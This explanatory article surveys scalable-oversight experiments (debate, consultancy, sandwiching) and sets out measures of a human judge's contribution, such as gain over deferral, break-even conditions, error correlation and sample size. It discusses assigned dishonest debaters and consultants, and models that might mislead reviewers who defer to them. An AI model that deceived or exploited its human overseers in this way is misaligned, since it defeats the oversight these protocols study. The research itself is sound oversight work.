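# Measuring the human judge's contribution in debate and sandwiching experiments

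## Debate, sandwiching and the question of who supplies the accuracy

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor is less able than the system. Researchers test methods for doing this by giving people (or weak models standing in for people) hard questions, letting them consult stronger models under fixed rules, and counting the right answers. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading scalable oversight protocol. Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) describes sandwiching as the dominant experimental design. Sandwiching uses a model that knows more than the people supervising it but less than experts.

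Debate and sandwiching experiments measure the combined accuracy of the person and the models. That accuracy alone does not show how much the person contributed, and in some experiments the model scored higher without a human judge.

### Why the judge is the weaker party

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted from working with limited human time to working with limited human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) meant the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

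A judge's ability matters because developers train models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training favours outputs like the ones they preferred. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if those people cannot tell a true output from a false one, the method teaches the model merely to sound truthful. Developers can solve this by hiring better judges, but only as long as better judges exist.

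*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can still do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can only recognise when the task is done well. A third kind of task has answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. AI models then have to do part of the checking, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much the person contributed.

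### Debate as first proposed

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a game in which two AI agents receive a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's errors pass. The verdict serves as the reward in training, a use that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still considers.

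"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have changed sides at every step, but has followed only one line of argument out of a very large number of possible ones. If the debaters are strong, one line should be enough, because a debater with a better reply would have used it.

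An analogy with computational complexity theory supports the idea. Suppose the judge is a program limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations. Alone, it can settle problems that are quick to solve. With one agent supplying solutions for it to check, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, it can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is much larger. For instance, to count the primes below some huge number, Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

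Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy. With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left for experiments to test. They also worried that people may cling to what they already believe or may not understand the debate. Their own experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, picked the pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time.

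In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. Later researchers mostly did the same, so debate has come to mean a protocol in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Because no AI system in 2018 could out-think a person, Irving and colleagues also proposed letting the debaters see something hidden from the judge, so that knowing more would stand in for thinking better. Most often, the models can read a text that the judge cannot, a design known as information asymmetry.

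### Sandwiching

Debate is a way of helping a judge, but the experimenter still has to find out whether the judge was right, and if a question is beyond everybody, nobody can check the answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, which Bowman and colleagues developed a year later. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without any help from experts or expert writings. The experts assess the result only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that experts can still check the work.

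Cotra gave the example of people with no medical training trying to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. The model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much that is outdated or wrong. In the full design, the non-experts would prompt or retrain the model until they were convinced, and clinicians would then compare the result with a model they had supervised themselves. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in which participants could only talk to a fixed model and an answer key replaced the experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the answer key and also replaced the non-experts with weaker large language models (LLMs).

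In a sandwiching experiment, the model starts out more accurate than the non-experts, so non-experts who copied its answers without reading them would score better than they did alone. An experimenter who compares people only with their own unaided scores would count this copying as a success.

### The two question sets

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of multiple-choice questions, which make the judge weak in different ways. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 6,737 four-option questions on texts of about 5,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. Writers who had read the whole text wrote the questions, and other people then had 45 seconds to search the text and answer each one. The questions that most of these people got wrong but careful readers got right form a hard subset, which makes up half the collection. The majority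 vote of three new readers with no time limit matched the answer key 93.5% of the time. In debate experiments, the judge usually does not see the story, and general knowledge is almost no help because the stories are invented.

The other collection, MMLU, comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. No text is hidden from the judge, so a judge who does badly lacks the knowledge. Online crowd workers scored 34.5%, against 25% for guessing, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The best model they tested in 2020 scored 48.9%, between the two, but models have long since moved above that range.

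### One question under four protocols

A hard question in QuALITY asks how a character named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The right answer is that she regrets reacting before watching all of it. One wrong option is that she is upset that it glorifies the military. A person who has not read the text has no good way to choose among the options.

In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge sees the question with two such options and first writes down how likely each one seems. One debater then defends the regret and the other the anger. Each has 750 characters a turn, of which 250 may be quotation from the text, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can rely on them. The judge can question both sides, revise the probabilities, and either stop or accept a small penalty for another round. The final probabilities are the verdict. In the debates with human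 debaters, judges saw on average 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues mainly used people as debaters, as a proxy for future AI systems, while the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) were models. Judges have less to do in some experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), they picked an answer, read a finished transcript with three short turns a side, and picked again.

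Assigned consultancy replaces the two debaters with a single consultant, who argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns. The judge questions the consultant and decides whether to believe it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant gets half the questions right. Half the time, the judge of the Sara question hears only the case for anger, and nobody points out what the consultant has left out. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who may be dishonest and no opponent to expose it.

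In open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give. The session may look the same to the judge, but the consultant is now right as often as the model is. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, that was 88% of the time on questions about a text the judge could not see, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 88%. If the model has misread Sara's story, the consultant argues in earnest for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues' judges, all of them models, tended to accept the consultant's answer, and scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's reply is in much the same position as these judges, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also likens everyday use to consultancy.

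Free conversation has the fewest rules. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the participant saw all four options and had five minutes, too little to read the story. Before picking an option, they could ask the model anything, such as what Sara does after the advertisement, which passage supports that, or whether the model is sure. Because the model gives its own view, Kenton and colleagues treat the set-up as similar to open consultancy.

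### A pair that does worse than the model

Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 two-option questions correctly alone and 85 with help from a model, and the model gets 88 when it answers the same questions directly. The model's help raised the person's score by 25, but deferral, which means accepting the model's answer without assessing it, would have brought the score to 88. On this measure, the person's own judgement lowered the score by three.

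The total of 85 also doesn't show what the person did. The person may have caught two of the model's twelve errors and overruled five of its right answers (88 + 2 − 5 = 85), or caught no errors and overruled three right answers. This difference matters because in the first case the person caught errors that the model had missed. If the experimenter publishes only the 60 and the 85, readers can't even tell that the total is lower than the model's own 88.

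People working with a model are sometimes no more accurate than the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult two-option questions, in fields such as law and surgery, and a conversation with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those who only conversed with the model scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. Those who also read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. Although gpt-3.5-turbo is several generations old, experiments with newer models still need a comparison with the model alone. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues,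 human judges went from 41.3% right before a debate to 57.6% after it, but how often Claude Opus 4.5, which argued both sides, would have picked the right statement by itself has to be measured separately.

Measuring the judge's contribution matters to anyone who relies on a human check. In training, a reviewer who agrees with whatever the model says approves its mistakes, and training then reinforces them. Kenton and colleagues warn of this amplification in open consultancy. In everyday use, an organisation may credit its reviewers with accuracy that comes from the model. Its accuracy figures will look good until the model meets a kind of question it gets wrong, or starts to mislead, and reviewers who defer to it will then make the same mistakes.

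Law and company practice already rely on such checks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from start to finish while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that this definition does not require the person to understand the work, and they argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They also know of no documented case of a leading lab using a protocol such as debate in production. The person who approves Claude's work is therefore probably closer to the judge in an open consultancy, who accepts or rejects one model's own answer without hearing an opponent argue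 against it.

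## Defining the human contribution as a difference between conditions

To measure what the judge contributed to an assisted score, the experimenter has to rerun the task without the models, without the judge or with a different judge, and compare the scores. The sign of the measured contribution can depend on the comparison used.

### Five measures

Uplift is assisted accuracy minus judge-alone accuracy, and measures how much the models helped the judge. Gain over deferral is assisted accuracy minus model-alone accuracy, and measures how much the judge improved on the model. Gain over deferral is zero for a judge who always defers.

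Gain over the better party is assisted accuracy minus judge-alone or model-alone accuracy, whichever is higher. Researchers who study human–AI teams call a positive result synergy or complementarity. In scalable oversight the model is usually the better party, and the measure then equals the gain over deferral. The two measures differ when the judge is better than the model. If the judge scores 80% alone, the model scores 70% alone, and the judge scores 75% with the model's help, the gain over deferral is five points but the gain over the better party is minus five.

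The judge-substitution difference is a human judge's accuracy minus a model judge's accuracy on the same task or transcript. It tests whether the judge needs to be a person.

Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from judge-alone accuracy to some ceiling that the help closes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced it for experiments in which a weak model labels the training data of a stronger one, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. There the floor is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. With a judge, the formula becomes:

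performance gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − judge-alone accuracy) / (ceiling − judge-alone accuracy)

The ceiling may be the accuracy of experts, or of judges who can read the hidden text.

In the earlier example, a person scores 60% alone and 85% with help from a model that scores 88%. Suppose also that a weaker model scores 80% when it judges in the person's place, and that experts score 95%.

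| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 85 − 60 | +25 points |
| Gain over deferral | 85 − 88 | −3 points |
| Gain over the better party | 85 − 88 | −3 points |
| Judge-substitution difference | 85 − 80 | +5 points |
| Performance gap recovered | 25 / 35 | 71% |

Performance gap recovered is positive whenever the uplift is, as long as the ceiling is above the judge's own accuracy, so its sign can't show that the judge did worse than the model. If the experimenter uses model-alone accuracy as the ceiling, the result is 25/28, or 89%, and anything under 100% means the judge did worse than they would have by always deferring to the model.

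The share of the gap that debate closes can depend heavily on the choice of ceiling. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used models from 2023, found that debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Model judges who could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. Earlier annotators who had read the stories scored 89%, and against that ceiling debate closed 28 of 29 points, or 97%. But the experimenters had kept only questions that every careful reader got right, and they regarded 89% as a lower bound. Against a ceiling of 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap for the same human judges.

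The people in that experiment beat the model judges by 12 points. In more recent experiments by Carro and colleagues, the sign of the judge-substitution difference depends on the model. Their human judges were right 57.6% of the time after the debate, which was 10 points better than Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and 33 points worse than GPT-5.2. Much of the gap with GPT-5.2 probably comes from its knowledge of the facts, since it was already right about 85% of the time before it read any debate.

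Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 human–AI experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), that shows the same conflict between measures on a larger scale. It found an average uplift of 0.64 standard deviations and an average gain over the better party of −0.23. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%, so the uplift was 14 points and the gain over deferral was −4. When the same experimenters had people classify birds, the people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%, better than either. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that uplift is the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where the model could do the task alone, uplift leaves out the comparison with the model's own score.

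### The break-even condition

Gain over deferral depends on three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy alone, r the judge's accuracy on the questions the model gets right, and s the judge's accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. The model is right on a share a of the questions, and the judge ends up right on a share r of those. On the remaining 1 − a, the judge ends up right on a share s. Therefore:

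assisted accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

Subtracting a gives:

gain over deferral = (1 − a)·s − a·(1 − r)

The first term, (1 − a)·s, is the share of questions on which the judge corrects the model. The second, a·(1 − r), is the share on which the judge overrules a right answer. The judge adds accuracy only if the first term is larger than the second. A judge who always defers to the model has r = 1 and s = 0, and so scores exactly a, the model's own accuracy.

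Suppose a = 0.90, r = 0.97 and s = 0.20, and the judge answers 1,000 questions. The model gets 900 right, and the judge wrongly overrules 27 of them. The model gets 100 wrong, and the judge corrects 20. The total is 900 − 27 + 20 = 893, or 89.3%, which is below the 90% from always deferring to the model. The judge would have to correct 27 of the 100 errors to break even, so s must exceed 0.27 for the judge to improve on deferral.

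Equivalently, s/(1 − r) must exceed a/(1 − a). If the questions have two options, s is the share of wrong answers that the judge overrules, and 1 − r is the share of right answers that the judge overrules. If the model is right 90% of the time, the first share must be more than nine times the second. For the judge in the example, it is 6.7 times the second.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a closely related condition and applies it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final diagnosis, so the corrections and wrong overrides can be counted. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with an AI that was right 73% of the time. They kept 94.5% of the AI's right answers (r), overruling 424, and corrected 42% of its wrong ones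 (s), a total of 1,199. Their final diagnoses were right 80% of the time.

In another of the studies, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They corrected 66% of its errors, a much higher share than the endoscopists did, but accepted only 80% of its correct answers. They made 203 corrections and 249 wrong overrides, so accuracy fell to 77%.

Clinicians working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, who overrode it wrongly more often than they corrected it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from stepping in. Their counts seem to contradict that explanation. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by trusting the AI too little. In all four studies, those who began with a wrong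 diagnosis and then saw a right one from the AI kept their own more often than they switched.

Because the same accuracy can come from very different values of r and s, an experimenter should report both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids plain accuracy for a related reason, which is that a judge can score well on it by giving the same verdict every time. In the paper's experiments, a model judge marked a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised s by making the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. It hardly changed how often the judge rejected a right one, so r held steady. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

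### The highest model accuracy at which a judge still helps

Solving the break-even condition for a gives the limit:

a < s / (s + 1 − r)

With r at 0.97, the limit is about 87% for s = 0.2, 94% for s = 0.5 and 97% for s = 1. So even a judge who corrects every error lowers the score once the model is more than about 97% accurate, because the 3% of right answers that the judge rejects outnumber all the wrong ones.

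As models improve, the judge must raise fewer false alarms to avoid lowering accuracy. If the model is right 99% of the time and the judge catches half of its errors, the judge can wrongly overrule no more than about one right answer in 200 before accuracy falls below the model's own. The possible gain also shrinks, since a perfect judge could add only one percentage point.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that in training, accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If accepting a wrong answer did five times as much harm, the 20 corrections in the example would offset 100 wrong overrides, and the judge would do much more good than harm. An experimenter still needs to know r and s to defend a judge on these grounds.

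The limits also assume that r and s stay the same as the model improves, which is probably false. A better model no longer makes the mistakes that people catch easily, so a value of s measured on an older model's errors is likely to be too high for a newer one. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy that would have this effect, in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Their s then depends on how many of the model's errors fall on questions they know, and a more capable model makes few errors on those questions.

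Help for the judge can raise r and lower s at the same time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, found that explanations of an AI's answers made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little net effect. The effect of help can also change with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people use an AI assistant to check the facts in AI-written sentences. Search results and quotations helped at first but stopped helping as people got better at the task, and assistance that steered people towards the AI's view became harmful.

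Feedback might improve these results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The gain over the better party was 0.12 standard deviations with such feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. Still, people in most of these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong, so the values of s may be lower than practised judges could reach.

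### Errors on the same questions

Two equally accurate parties can help each other only if they get different questions wrong. If both answer 80% of questions correctly and miss the same 20%, neither can correct the other's mistakes.

Error correlation measures how far their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always go wrong together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use it to calculate how often both are wrong. For two parties with the same error rate e and an error correlation ρ:

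share both get wrong = e² + ρ·e·(1 − e)

If two parties are each right 80% of the time, they are both wrong 4% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. Someone who always knew which one to believe would therefore score 96%, 88% or 80%.

Choosing between the two parties' answers is a separate problem. At a correlation of 0 they disagree on 32% of the questions, and tossing a coin on those questions brings the score back to 80%. Choosing is easier when the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time, and people improved more on the better party's score when the adviser's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. Jain and colleagues also found that people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the statements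 the AI was unsure about, which let the researchers combine the two sets of ratings by confidence.

Correlated errors can be especially damaging when the judge is weak. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone and the model 90%. If their errors are independent, the judge is right on 60% of the questions the model gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 16%. Guo and colleagues derive an approximate correlation threshold above which combining the two parties can't help, but it covers only rules that combine finished answers and confidence scores. It doesn't cover discussions that produce new answers, so a debate may still help above the threshold by showing the judge something new.

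Models seem to share many of their errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took several votes from the same model judge and found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 on one set of questions. One vote from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time. Mixing judges from different model families did not make their errors independent either. A person less accurate than a model judge might therefore still correct more of the debaters' mistakes, if the person goes wrong on different questions. To check whether people do, an experimenter has to compare answers question by question.

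### How many judgements an experiment needs

The differences that matter here are often only a few points, and small experiments can easily miss them. Suppose an experimenter wants to tell an accuracy of 85% from one of 89%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance (or "power") of finding a real one. The approximate number of judgements needed in each condition is:

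n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.89, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.0979) / 0.0016, or about 1,100 judgements per condition. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also uses this type of approximation.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. By the same formula, detecting a difference that large requires about 350 independent judgements per condition, so 448 was a reasonable number, though it would have been far too few to detect a difference of four points.

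Those 448 judgements were not independent, however, because judges did seven to nine tasks each on average. An experimenter learns less from ten answers by one person than from one answer each by ten people, since a good judge tends to get all ten right. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges of debates between people were right 84% of the time overall, but the two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates.

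If each judge gives m answers, and c is the correlation between answers from the same judge, the experimenter has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)·c. With ten answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so a sample of 1,100 judgements has to grow to about 2,100. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues planned for 106 people to answer 48 questions each, for a total of more than 5,000 answers. According to their simulations, this would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points.

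Repeated questions cause the same problem. If ten judges answer one unusually easy question, the experimenter has ten right answers but has learned about only one question. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, ran each task 13 times. The factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 13 runs gave as much information as between one and about five independent runs. Different questions about the same text also overlap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this overlap tripled the margin of error on one reading test, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision it had seemed to have.

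A paired design needs fewer questions because both conditions use the same ones, so a hard question lowers both scores and its effect largely cancels out. Only the questions on which the two conditions disagree provide evidence about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains in its power calculation. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree, the experimenter needs roughly 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)² questions.

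For gain over deferral with two-option questions, d is the rate of corrections plus the rate of wrong overrides. Suppose the model scores 89% and the assisted judge 85%, with corrections on 3% of the questions and wrong overrides on 7%. Then d is 10%, and about 490 questions are enough, instead of 1,100 per condition. Having each judge answer several questions still raises the number needed, so the best design uses many judges with few questions each. It also records the model's own answer to every question they see.

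A very small difference takes a large sample to detect, even with pairing. In the example with a = 0.90, r = 0.97 and s = 0.20, the judge lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. Detecting that loss would take about 30,000 judgements per condition in an unpaired experiment and about 7,500 questions in a paired one.

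## Measuring what the judge knows before getting help

Underestimating judge-alone accuracy inflates the measured uplift by the same number of points. Experimenters can measure judge-alone accuracy with a separate group of people who get no help, or by having the same people answer before they get any. They can also let people search for the answer themselves under a time limit, or hide the source text so that people can do little more than guess. The choice of method can change the measured uplift by more than 20 points.

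### Separate groups and first answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured unaided accuracy with a separate group. These 180 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions alone and scored 70.2%. Another 354 took it while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. They scored 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. These two scores average about 69%, so combining them would make the model seem to have had almost no effect.

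The experimenters assigned people at random, so the two groups should have been about equally able. Nobody in the assisted group had already committed to an answer. But a separate group requires more participants, and the experimenter can't see whose mind the model changed.

Each person can also answer some questions with help and others without. This design needs fewer people, but practice can distort the result. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that judges were about four points more accurate on their last ten tasks than on their first ten, whether or not they had help. If everyone had done the unaided tasks first, some of that improvement would have been counted as uplift. To prevent this, Parrish and colleagues varied the order. They also never gave anyone the same question twice.

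Asking judges for an answer before they get help lets researchers subtract starting differences between groups and see who changed their mind. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate, but about half of that gap came from consultancy making judges less accurate, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

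First answers also show when judges start below chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right only 41.3% of the time before the debate, almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This was partly because the researchers designed the experiment so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

The drawback is anchoring, in which people stick too closely to their first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI tool that was right 94% of the time. Eleven saw the tool's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then changed only 5% of those the tool disagreed with.

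Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to agree most. When the tool was right about these, radiologists who had answered before seeing its output were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. When it was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. The differences and the experiment were both small, but the results suggest that answering first lowers r, the judge's accuracy where the model is right, and raises s, the judge's accuracy where it is wrong. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, but experts who did so also made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

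Experimenters who ask people for an answer before showing them any help may underestimate how much people would gain from seeing the help straight away, and overestimate how well they would resist bad advice. Model judges avoid this problem. Kenton and colleagues could have a model answer the question directly in one session and judge the debate in another, with no memory of its first answer.

With either method, people may already know some of the answers. Judges who defer only on unfamiliar questions can therefore beat both baselines without assessing any arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspected that prior knowledge had inflated the results of earlier sandwiching experiments, so they chose questions that people without specialist training would find hard.

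### Judges with the text but little time

A time limit weakens the judge by leaving too little time to read the whole text, even though all of it is available. The baseline therefore measures how well people search, and it changes with the length of the limit. Reading arguments also leaves the judge less time to search.

Parrish and colleagues used this design to test the simplest possible debate. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from a draft of QuALITY and defend one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, plus one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

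The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. For about half the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. So the quotations seem to have helped, but adding the arguments did not raise scores further.

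These figures show how much the baseline matters. The same 71.7% can count as a large gain or a small loss:

| What the baseline judge has | Baseline accuracy | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the judge guesses | 50% | +21.7 points |
| The story for 90 seconds | 68.0% | +3.7 points |
| The story and the quotations | 73.3% | −1.6 points |

The time limit seems to have made little difference. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues found similar accuracy with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Most judges in the main experiment answered before their time ran out. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the 91 respondents said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments, but they were no more or less accurate than the rest.

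Debate may have failed to help because neither side had to answer the other. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to add a counter-argument to each argument. They tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain, and at first they earned the most by abstaining whenever they were less than 60% sure.

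After both rounds, judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% and abstained on the rest. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to encourage more abstention, judges were wrong a little over 13% of the time either way. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, but with only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. It also had no story-only condition, because the first experiment had already shown that quotations helped. It therefore measured what arguments add to quotations, not the full uplift over the story alone.

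### Judges who cannot see the text

Information asymmetry, in which only the debaters can read the story, largely solves the problem of prior knowledge. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Each person also judged only one question per story, because a debate about one question can give away the answer to another.

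Judge-alone accuracy close to 50% leaves plenty of room for uplift, but measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges who could not see the story scored 60% without help, perhaps because some wrong options sounded unlikely.

The uplift is hard to interpret. Suppose the story about Sara and the Chevrolet advertisement contains a line in which she admits that she spoke too soon. The debater defending the right answer can quote it, and the judge only has to read it. Accuracy goes up because the judge has learned a fact. The judge may also have weighed the arguments well, but we can't tell that from the score. Michael and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle.

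Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, although they saw less of the story. Over a whole session, human debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average and human consultants 5.8%, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. But it matters which passages judges saw, because a consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the decisive one, while in a debate the opponent will quote it. To separate the effect of the quoted facts from that of the arguments, researchers would have to show some judges only the quotations, as Parrish and colleagues did. Michael and colleagues had no such condition.

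Verified quotations are also essential when the judge can't see the text. Without them, the debater who claims that Sara was angry could invent a line in which she shouts at the screen. The opponent would call it a fake, and the judge could not tell which of them was lying. Because the software marks genuine quotations, both debaters have to explain the same words. For other tasks, the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* suggests links to scientific papers, or code that the judge can run.

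A genuine quotation can mislead if the debater cuts it short or takes it out of context. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment learned to ask consultants to extend their quotations, or to quote from parts of the story they had not yet discussed. A dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, which the judge could not check.

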